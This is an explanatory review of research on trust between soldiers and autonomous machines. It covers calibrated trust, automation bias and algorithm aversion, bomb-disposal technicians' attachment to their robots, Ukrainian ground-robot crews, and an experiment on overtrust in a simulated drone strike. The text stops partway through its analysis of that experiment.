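# Trust and responsibility in small teams that work with autonomous machines: what research on soldiers and robots shows

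## What does it mean to trust a machine the right amount?

Human-machine teaming means giving people and machines a shared task, with the machine doing some of the sensing, moving, recommending or shooting. Armies have worked this way since bomb-disposal units began sending remote-controlled robots toward suspicious objects, and they now do it with drones, armed ground vehicles and software that proposes targets. Research on these teams grew out of older studies of pilots, ship crews and factory operators, which supplied most of its vocabulary. Its central problem is how people should rely on a machine that is good but imperfect. They benefit most when they rely on it where it works and check it where it doesn't. People who rely on it everywhere, or nowhere, lose part of the benefit, and some of them would have done better without the machine.

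### The teams and their machines

In a bomb-disposal team, one soldier drives a tracked robot with a camera and a gripper up to the object while the others keep their distance. In a drone crew, one person flies, another watches the video and often a third authorises strikes. An infantry squad may share a motorised cart that takes ammunition forward and brings wounded people back. Some teams now fight entirely from a distance. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes a Ukrainian action near Dobropillya in which drone operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers, without any Ukrainian infantry taking part.

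These machines differ in how much steering they need. A teleoperated machine, such as the classic bomb-disposal robot, does only what its driver commands, moment by moment. A semi-autonomous machine handles part of the job. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of American plans for human-machine teams, gives the example of a convoy in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. RAND researchers estimated that this convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions itself.

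Few ground robots have reached that last stage, partly because even good machine vision fails on churned-up terrain. In November 2026 a Ukrainian regiment reported that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* called this the first autonomous combat mission by a ground robot, though the outlet has Ukrainian state backing and the regiment is the only source. The robot drove itself along a route that soldiers had chosen beforehand and scanned with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. This division of work is common, so "do you trust the robot?" is usually too coarse a question, because a soldier might reasonably trust the steering and distrust everything else.

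The use of ground robots has spread quickly. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Nearly every Ukrainian brigade has a ground-robot unit, and the vast majority of missions are supply runs. Units have a reason to log every successful mission because each one earns them points toward new equipment, but more complete logging is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter 97, adds that by July Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots, twice as many as it bought in all of 2025.

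Russia also uses ground robots widely, though how widely is uncertain. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 was 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Armed assaults by robots alone remain risky. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes one that Russian drones defeated.

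Research on trust in autonomous machines also applies to software that recommends targets. Such software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes an action that a person may accept or reject. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to US forces. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, attributes almost all of 13,500 American strikes to Maven.

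Such software also lets a small team do work that once needed a large one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which before the war used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The paper also lists Ukrainian systems of the same general type, including Delta and Kropyva. A team of twenty cannot recheck work that once took two thousand people, so it has to decide which outputs to accept without checking.

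### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust between people, inside organisations and toward machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. By this definition, a soldier needs to trust a mine-clearing robot when walking behind it down a mined road, but not when watching it cross an empty car park.

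Reliance is what a person does with the machine, such as following it, checking it, overriding it or leaving it in the truck. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain they take from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine (for example, that it found the last six mines) shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts an aid may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so trust guides it but doesn't fully determine it.

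Other scholars define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies probably arises because some researchers ask people how they feel while others record what they do, and both call it trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. A soldier's trust can be right on average and still be badly wrong in particular cases, which the review describes using two more terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a machine ranges from excellent to poor and the soldier's trust hardly changes, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional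 specificity, the soldier trusts the steering and the target recognition to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as conditions change, even from one minute to the next.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that can support such discriminating trust: the machine's record of performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. For example, some mine detectors respond to metal. A soldier who knows only such a detector's record has to wait for it to fail in rubble before trusting it less there, while one who knows how it works can guess before the first failure that scrap metal and reinforcing steel will cause false alarms.

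### Misuse, disuse and two biases

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the matching behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Lee and See give an example of each. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) observed that the literature reports both faults in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory.

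Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without much thought for human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever is left over. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so a soldier who misuses a machine may be coping with a job that someone else designed badly.

Automation bias is the form of misuse that worries people most about decision-support systems. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a drone crew fires on a farm truck that the software has marked as hostile. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when the crew overlooks a real threat because no box appeared around it on the screen. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing prompts a second look. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research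 centre at Georgetown University, lists harms from over-reliance that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject correct advice from a machine, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is the more reliable judge. Strictly, the term applies only if the person would be more willing to accept the same advice from a human. Someone who would reject it from either source may just be stubborn, or may have good reason to trust what they saw themselves.

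Automation bias and aversion do not seem to be two ends of one scale. Kahn and colleagues write that a person with strong automation bias must have little aversion, but that a person without automation bias need not be averse to anything and may simply be using the system as intended. Their first claim seems doubtful. It holds for someone who follows the machine every time, but not for a soldier who follows a detector where it performs badly and ignores it where it performs well. That soldier commits both errors, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would reduce the first error and increase the second.

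### A bomb detector in open ground and in rubble

In an invented example, a soldier judges suspicious objects correctly 70% of the time, whatever the terrain. A detector is right 85% of the time in open ground and 60% in rubble. The team meets 100 objects, 60 in open ground and 40 in rubble.

| What the soldier does | Correct in open ground (of 60) | Correct in rubble (of 40) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
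| Never follows the detector | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Follows it only in open ground | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Follows it only in rubble | 42 | 24 | 66 |

The detector's average is 75%, so a soldier who believes it is right three times in four is correct. But a soldier who therefore follows it everywhere makes 4 more errors per 100 objects than necessary. A soldier who follows it on a random half of the objects in each terrain gets only about 72 or 73 right, which is worse than always following it. The gain comes entirely from knowing where the detector is good. The bottom row shows that a soldier who relies on it in the wrong places does worse than one who doesn't use it at all.

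The soldier's choice matters only when the soldier and the detector disagree. If they err independently, they disagree on about 22 of the 60 objects in open ground, and the detector is right in about 15 of those cases. In rubble they disagree on about 18 of 40, and the soldier is right in about 11. Even the best soldier in the table, who scores 79, follows wrong advice about 6 times in open ground and rejects right advice about 7 times in rubble. An observer might count those 13 cases as automation bias and algorithm aversion, even though the soldier relied on the detector as well as the available information allowed. Single errors are therefore weak evidence of bad trust. Better evidence is a pattern of reliance that does not adjust to the conditions, or an error that the person had the means to catch.

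So far every mistake has counted equally, but missing a bomb is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose that 4 of the 40 objects in rubble are real bombs. The soldier finds 3 of them and correctly clears 25 of the 36 harmless objects, which makes 28 correct, with 1 missed bomb and 11 false alarms. On a sensitive setting, the detector finds all 4 bombs but clears only 20 harmless objects, which makes 24 correct, with 16 false alarms. Suppose also that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (an hour of wasted work, perhaps) and a missed bomb does *M* units. The soldier's mistakes then do *M* + 11 units of harm and the detector's do 16. If a missed bomb is worse than five false alarms, the soldier should follow the detector in rubble too, even though this reduces the total number of objects judged correctly from 79 to 75.

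In rubble, 16 of the detector's 20 alarms are false, so a soldier who is right to obey it will usually find nothing. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a human-factors paper, explains that designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Frequent false alarms can then lead operators to ignore the system, which the paper calls the "cry-wolf" effect. Rare hazards make the problem worse, because nearly everything the detector examines is harmless. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering how rare the hazard is.

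The example also shows how trust differs from reliance. The soldier should have little confidence that any given alarm means a bomb, but should still respond to every alarm as if it did. On these figures, the soldier can be completely confident that there is no bomb when the detector is silent.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly, and the obvious way to measure it is to have people rate statements on a questionnaire. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, but what they measure depends heavily on the statements. Kahn and colleagues used seven statements, including whether AI is exciting, sinister or more accurate than people, which measure attitudes to AI in general. Calibrated trust concerns one machine doing one task under particular conditions, and a person can be enthusiastic about AI while rightly doubting a particular detector's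 results in rubble.

People's answers about trust also depend on the question. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trust AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans. They also cite a study of negative attitudes toward robots in which the American participants had the most positive views.

A second approach records what people do with advice. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers knew the right answer, so when the algorithm disagreed with a participant, they could sort the response into one of four groups: following wrong advice (automation bias), rejecting right advice (algorithm aversion), following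 right advice, and rejecting wrong advice. They did this only for the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. That restriction addresses the problem of the 79-point soldier, because people who could have checked have less excuse for responding wrongly.

Counting how often people switch to the machine's answer misses some cases. When a person's first answer already agrees with the machine's, they don't switch, so the researcher cannot tell a careful person from one who would have accepted anything. The count also misses errors of omission, which happen when the machine gives no advice.

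Researchers can also study trust by observing what people do. They can count how often people open the raw video before accepting a recommendation, or plant a failure and see who notices. The results do not always match what people say about themselves. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation seemed to be the riskier group. Yet when the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more research.

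Some researchers use brain recordings or facial expressions instead. These measures detect anxiety, vigilance or emotion, and researchers still have to infer trust from those states.

How people act on a machine's output can differ from how much they trust it, for reasons that have little to do with the machine. An operating procedure may require them to act on the output, or they may not have time to check it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators of current targeting systems have very little time to review what they receive. An analyst in that position might approve a recommendation while doubting it, and the approval would look the same in a log as one given with full confidence.

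Skill is another reason. Kahn and colleagues gave their aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. Average trust scores were nearly the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the cadets switched only a little more than half as often as the public. During practice, the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are usually right have less to gain from changing their minds. The cadets were just as reluctant to switch when the advice came from a human analyst.

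## Do soldiers become attached to their robots, and does it change what they do?

Some soldiers who work with the same robot for months grow attached to it, meaning they form an emotional bond with that particular machine. They name it, talk to it while steering and feel a loss when a bomb destroys it. Soldiers can be attached to a robot without trusting it, just as people can love an old car they expect to break down. Attachment could still change how a team relies on the robot. A bomb technician might approach a bomb in person to spare the robot, or keep using a worn-out robot when there is a better one in the truck. There is fairly good evidence that some soldiers feel attached to their robots, but almost none that this changes their decisions.

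### Carpenter's interviews with bomb-disposal personnel

The most detailed evidence comes from Carpenter's doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), for which she interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel. News stories had already reported that technicians were bonding with their robots, but Carpenter found no published research that based its conclusions on soldiers' own accounts. She discusses her later book on the subject, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces*, in ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016).

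She recruited participants from March to August 2011 through posts on Facebook and LinkedIn, e-mails to members of ordnance companies, and flyers in veterans' hospitals and in coffeehouses near bases. Volunteers had to have served in the US military, trained with robots and used them in the field. She excluded people whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous machines. Each participant received $35. Referrals from other participants worked best, and because the first volunteers came from bomb disposal, everyone else did too, although she hadn't planned this. The 22 men and one woman were aged 22 to 49 and had served for 13 years on average. Fifteen served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps.

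Each session took about an hour. Participants answered a questionnaire about their background and then talked for about 40 minutes, nine of them face to face and 14 over Skype. Carpenter had 12 main questions and followed up on whatever seemed important. She asked everyone to define "robot" twice, in the questionnaire and again at the end of the interview, to compare the two answers.

Carpenter and another doctoral student read the transcripts separately and labelled passages by topic, in three rounds. They began with 38 labels that drew on earlier research on human-robot teams, and made notes on passages that didn't fit. They refined the labels in the second round and grouped them into themes in the third, comparing their readings as they went. Two serving bomb-disposal technicians then reviewed the findings and broadly agreed with them. One of them, whom Carpenter had interviewed, asked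 her to change "always" to "can" in his remark about having problems with robots.

This kind of analysis is good at finding the different ways people talk about something but poor at measuring how common each one is. Carpenter describes patterns and gives few counts, so her study doesn't show what share of technicians name their robots.

### A tool called Elly

Carpenter found two main themes. The first is relations between teammates, whom the interviewees described in terms of family and trust. They rarely applied the same expectations to robots. She calls the second the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". Technicians regarded the robot as an essential tool whose limits they had to know thoroughly, and all 23 defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Yet many also treated it as part of themselves, as an animal or as something like a person. "Dilemma" may be too strong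 a word, since the interviewees she quotes don't sound torn about what to do. She mostly documents an inconsistency in how people talked about their robots, and several of them laughed about it.

Some operators spoke of the robot as an extension of themselves. David, a 22-year-old Army sergeant, called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, half-joked that you can tell an operator's attitude from how the robot works. When Carpenter asked Jed, from the Navy, to design the perfect robot, he described a remote-controlled copy of himself. Carpenter cites research by Groom and colleagues (2009) suggesting that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human, which would fit a tracked machine with a gripper.

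For others the robot was a mascot. Wade, a soldier, named his Fido because he looked after it like a dog, and a colleague called Edison had "Ed" written on his robot's arm. (Carpenter gave people and robots pseudonyms.) Brady's team called its robot Elly. He would coax it with "C'mon honey" while taking a device apart, and he hosed it down after missions. Connor's team slept in its truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the centre aisle, and the most junior member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with. An explosion later destroyed Danielle. The team chose its robots' names by vote, often picking those of film stars or musicians. Not every team named its robots. Jed had served in a younger team that did and an older one in which the idea never came up.

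Much of this was humour. Ben, from the Air Force, told Carpenter about a friend in Iraq whose robot was blown up while he was operating it. The next day a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Ben said losing a robot brought "a sense of loss", though nothing close to seeing a friend wounded. Jed described more mixed feelings about losing one. He recalled anger, then some sadness about a robot that had "given its life to save you", then relief because it was just a machine and nobody was hurt, but he ended with "Poor little fella."

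Carpenter compares this to what Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon call ethopoeia, which means responding to a thing as if it were human while knowing that it doesn't warrant such treatment. Nass and Moon thought computer users do this without noticing, but Carpenter's technicians mostly did it knowingly. She points out that people also name cars, tanks and rifles, so a name alone is weak evidence of a bond. Still, her interviewees talked this way about robots and not about their other everyday tools. In *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview about the study published by the Center for the Study of the Drone, she notes that the robot has a body, moves around and does work that a person or an animal might do.

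Fondness was mixed with other feelings, and for some people it was not the main one. Aaron, a soldier, said that if his team felt anything toward a robot, it was usually "anger and frustration". The radio link would drop, or the robot would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Sarah, also in the Army, could lose her bearings completely when the link failed for two or three seconds. Mino, from the Air Force, had little confidence in a robot that swerved, knocked things over and ran out of battery. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes similar difficulties for an American operator who drove a TALON, the same model as Elly, every day in Afghanistan in 2013. On one mission the operator spent nearly forty minutes inching it along. A technician can evidently be fond of a robot and still doubt that it will work, so measuring attachment would be a poor way to measure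 trust.

### Sending the robot or sparing it

Carpenter asked participants whether danger to a robot had ever affected their decisions. Brady answered "yes and no". If nobody knew what pulling on part of a device would do, he would send the robot, because the alternative was a person in a bomb suit. He didn't think he would miss any particular robot, since the unit had spares. But every robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and if he lost one after four months, he would have to "learn a whole new robot".

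That last reason is about skill, and it would have applied even if Brady had disliked Elly. A technician who knows exactly how far a gripper overshoots is safer near a detonator than one who is still learning this, so preferring the familiar machine can be sensible.

Other interviewees protected their robots out of concern for themselves. Wade kept Fido clean, charged and safely stowed because, if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Jed said that losing a robot left him "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck. An operator with no feelings for the machine would have looked after it for the same reason, so it is hard to infer affection from care. The two motives would lead to different decisions only in special cases, for example when a spare with identical controls is ready and the operator still holds the old robot back. Carpenter's interviewees describe no such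 decision. Brady's comes closest, because he had spares, but he said that only the relearning bothered him.

Carpenter reports that her participants said danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. In her discussion, however, she writes that she had less information about whether treating robots socially affected decisions or missions, and she recommends further research.

Her caution seems right, because people may not know or may not admit that affection influenced them. Several interviewees said they had learned to set emotion aside during a mission and deal with it later. That habit might keep fondness out of their decisions, but it might also keep them from noticing its influence. Bomb-disposal culture also gives technicians a strong reason to say that people come first, since admitting that they had exposed a teammate to danger to save a robot would mean confessing to a serious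 failure. Carpenter could not check their accounts by watching them work.

The sample raises further doubts. The twenty-three volunteers partly recruited one another, so they may share jokes and habits that other units lack, and people with a good robot story may have been keener to take part. They all worked with robots that needed a human operator to guide them, so it makes sense that operators would feel that a robot was an extension of their hands. Carpenter's interviews can't show whether someone who works beside a robot that picks its own route would feel this less, or would find it easier to see the robot as a teammate.

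### Funerals, a colonel's order and an experiment

Some press coverage made stronger claims than the study did. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presents its headline as Carpenter's conclusion, but in the dissertation it is a possibility she wanted to investigate. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* is closer to what she found. It quotes her as saying that participants clearly defined the robot as a tool, "yet they still struggled with how to interact with it".

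The best-known claim, that soldiers hold funerals for robots, is not among Carpenter's findings. Gizmodo's *Soldiers are developing relationships with their battlefield robots* mentions funerals while introducing her study, which could lead readers to think she documented them. The closest thing to a robot funeral in her findings is the sign outside Ben's friend's base, which was a joke.

There is somewhat better evidence for a milder custom. Macmillan (2010), in Tufts University's journal, reports that soldiers sent back many destroyed robots with American flags draped over them and letters about how they were destroyed. She describes Gordon, a robot that went to Iraq in the summer of 2007 and came back in a box within three months, and quotes a soldier who wrote about "Gordon's final days" and explained that a bomb had gone off about ten feet away. The quotation is direct evidence about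 one robot, but the wider custom rests on her general statement, and the flags could have been a tribute, a joke or both. Some units may well have held mock funerals, or even sincere ones, but these accounts don't establish how many did or what the soldiers felt.

In a second famous story, Joel Garreau reported in the *Washington Post* in 2007 on a test of a mine-clearing robot. The robot was built to step on mines, lose a leg each time and continue on its remaining legs. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the Army colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it "inhumane". Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reproduces the passage. New Atlas retells the story, citing the *Post*, and adds that the robot's designer, Mark Tilden, was working at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

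Both versions name Tilden but not the colonel. The passage describes what Tilden felt and asked, so he was probably the source. The retellings add no second witness, so the story rests on one newspaper article and perhaps one man's memory. It may well be true, but people have relied on it more than this evidence justifies.

Even if every detail is accurate, the story is apparently about pity for a robot that looked as if it was suffering, not attachment in the usual sense. Nothing in it suggests that the colonel had worked with this robot or would have missed it, and he might have felt the same about any robot that limped. Ending the demonstration also had little consequence, because nobody was waiting to cross the minefield. He might have let the robot continue without hesitation if the alternative had been sending a soldier.

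In *Saving the Robot or the Human?*, Nijssen and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine dilemmas in which they could save a group of humans by sacrificing one individual. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was plainly a machine. People were less willing to sacrifice a robot when the researchers had described it as having humanlike thoughts and feelings.

The result suggests that ideas about a robot's mind can affect how people weigh it against human lives, at least on paper. It doesn't carry over easily to bomb disposal. The participants risked nothing, had no history with the robot and learned about its supposed feelings from a story. If a robot really could suffer, that would also be a moral reason to spare it, whether or not anyone was attached to it. Brady called Elly "honey" without apparently believing that she could feel pain. A better test would use soldiers,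 a robot that they had worked with for months and a choice with real costs. (Whether a humanlike design makes people follow a machine's advice is a separate matter, and there the effect appears to be small.)

### Ukrainian crews and their machines

Ukraine's ground-robot crews have good reason to become attached to their robots, since they use them every day and owe their safety to them. But many have little time to get to know a particular one, whereas Brady had months with his. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* that a commander in the Khartia unit says robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15.

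Some crews talk about their robots much as the American technicians did. In March 2026, Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade published a video of soldiers recovering damaged robots near Pokrovsk. Litnarovych, in *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their "Wounded" Robot Comrade From the Frontline*, quotes the brigade as calling the robots "our brothers-in-arms" and saying it does not leave the wounded behind. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026), soldiers joke that a robot with a damaged wheel has had a limb amputated but will more or less live. The brigade also called the robots expensive and often expendable. It made the video for the public, so "brothers-in-arms" may overstate the soldiers' attachment.

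Other soldiers reject such attachment. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report on a robot unit called NC13, includes the remark that "we don't need to feel for them" and that a robot is "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

An officer with the callsign "Witcher", who built up the robot unit of the 32nd Mechanized Brigade, is closer to this second view. In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), he refers to comrades by their callsigns but doesn't refer to any of his robots by an individual name. He says that his unit lost 38 robots in more than 500 missions, and that this "means 38 living people". That figure is probably too high, because some of the soldiers sent instead would have survived (he puts a flamethrower operator's odds on such a mission at about 50-50), but it shows that he values the robots for the lives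 they save. "Hornet", an operator in Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*, makes a similar calculation in money, starting from the fifteen million that he says his life is worth to the state.

Yet crews do risk their lives to fetch broken robots, which at first looks like the strongest evidence that attachment affects decisions. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that soldiers have to walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack when a robot gets stuck in mud. "Witcher" describes crews who drive up to a stranded robot, hook it to a cable, cut its track and tow it away. Russian forces know that someone will come, so they sometimes land a drone nearby to ambush the crew. One platoon commander refused to send his men until a Ukrainian drone had flown over the area. It spotted a waiting Russian drone, which the soldiers shot down before they went in.

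The reasons crews give are mostly about supply. Demand for robots far exceeds deliveries, and "Witcher" says that a single Starlink satellite terminal can outlast three of them. NextGen Defense also says that units recover robots for motors and electronics they can use to repair other machines, even though it calls the damaged robots "wounded comrades". Recovering a damaged robot may save a crew from having to carry ammunition forward on foot later.

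"Witcher" himself had a narrow escape after such a trip. He and two comrades, "Swede" and "Joker", went out to two robots that had got stuck on their way to a wounded soldier. One had a cracked track with wire tangled in it and the other had an electronic fault. They could not get the machines moving, so they cut off the cameras and the Starlink and prepared to leave. They missed their vehicle by minutes and came under rocket fire. They also found the wounded soldier and decided to bring him out themselves. Later, with 15 kilometres still to walk, "Witcher" suggested that "Swede", who had bad legs, stay behind with the equipment so that a vehicle could collect him in the morning. "Swede" refused, because the three had come together and would leave together.

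Loyalty to people, rather than to the robots, clearly affected a decision here. The men salvaged what was worth money from the robots, and "Witcher" was then willing to give up even that.

Some people take risks for robots they have never worked with. *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a resident near the front cleared an obstacle from the path of a National Guard robot during a combat mission. The following month, two people on bicycles used a rope to haul a combat robot out of the mud, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*. All three presumably wanted to help their army. Since people take such risks without a bond to the particular machine, a crew's risky rescue of its robot is not good evidence of one.

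Units give the dangerous work to another robot where they can. The 42nd Brigade is building a robot to retrieve others that are stuck or damaged, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. A soldier in an evacuation team told Asia Times that his unit never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job.

The most intense feelings in these accounts arise when the robot is carrying someone. The Standard's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues* describes pilots haunted by the wounded soldiers they failed to bring back. One pilot, "Magician", thought his passenger was dead when the robot hit a mine, then saw a figure crawling away from the smoke. The team sent a second robot, and he says his whole body shook as he drove, except for the fingers on the controls. A researcher who measured only his distress at the explosion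 might mistake it for grief over a machine. Losing a robot can also put someone else in immediate danger. Euromaidan Press reports that when a drone knocked out an evacuation robot, the commander faced the risk instead, much as Wade had feared he himself would if he lost Fido.

Neither these accounts nor Carpenter's interviews contain a clear case of a crew taking a foolish risk for a favourite robot, and no study has shown that attachment changed a decision on a mission. Such risks still can't be ruled out, because the accounts come from journalists' interviews and army publicity, and the crews have reasons to sound brave, grateful or thrifty.

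Showing that attachment changes what soldiers do would require comparing a familiar robot with an unfamiliar one that is just as useful. Ukrainian units already log their missions, so a researcher could check whether crews become more reluctant to send a robot down dangerous routes the longer they have had it. The result would be hard to interpret, because an older robot is usually more worn, so losing it matters less and crews would be more willing to risk it. In a cleaner test, researchers would give operators two robots in the same condition with identical controls, one of which the operators had used for months, and record which one they sent toward a bomb.

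## When do people follow a machine that is wrong?

People will follow a machine they first saw a few minutes ago, even when it is wrong, although bonding with a robot takes months. Most experiments on this use civilians, some of whom act as soldiers for an hour. The experiments show fairly convincingly that wrong advice sways people who are unsure of their own answer and can't check the machine's. It is harder to say whether those people trust the machine too much, because the experimenters usually hid the facts that would have justified doubting it.

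### A simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had civilians play drone operators who identified enemies with a robot's help. Each of the 12 trials began with eight grey aerial photographs, shown for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen while the participant tried to remember which symbol it had carried. The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

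The robot disagreed with participants on half of the trials regardless of who was right, so its opinion was no help in finding the correct answer. Participants didn't know this, and they never learned whether any of their answers were correct. The robot had told them that it could process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing wouldn't seem like a safe choice.

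The first experiment used 135 students. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and the rest saw a projection of it. In the second experiment, 423 American adults each worked online with one of three virtual robots.

| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
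| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

The drops in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. On the other half, people hardly ever changed their answers, so over the whole task accuracy fell by about 9 points for the students and about 12 for the online group.

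The students still relied partly on their own memory. If their first answers were equally accurate on both kinds of trial, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The online figures are harder to reconcile. Someone who reversed 67.3% of answers at random would have ended up with about 45% correct, so a result of 41.3% suggests that people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The first answers may have been unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed, or the figures may describe slightly different sets of trials, but either way the advice made people much less accurate.

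The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people reversed their answers, but they did so slightly more often when it had a humanlike manner. When the adviser disagreed with them, online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers if it was the humanoid, 68.9% if it was a box with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1% if it was the same box giving its verdicts as text instead of speech.

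The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. Participants who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their answers because they believed the robot was competent, and not merely to conform. This is plausible, but participants gave the ratings after the task, so some may have called the robot intelligent because they had just spent 12 trials deferring to it.

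### How much deference was reasonable?

Suppose a participant is right with probability *p* and thinks the robot is right with probability *q*, and that the two make mistakes independently. There are only two answers, so when they disagree, one of them must be right. The odds that it is the robot are *q*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *q*), which favour the robot whenever *q* is greater than *p*. A student who is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time should therefore be about 61% confident in the robot's answer when they disagree. If the student has no other clue, it is best to switch every time, and a reversal rate of 58% is too low by that standard.

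Students also used their own confidence, which is usually a clue to whether an answer is right. Those who kept their answer had given it an average confidence of 66, against 49 for those who reversed. If a person believes the robot is fairly good, it is sensible to switch when the memory is faint and stay when the memory is clear.

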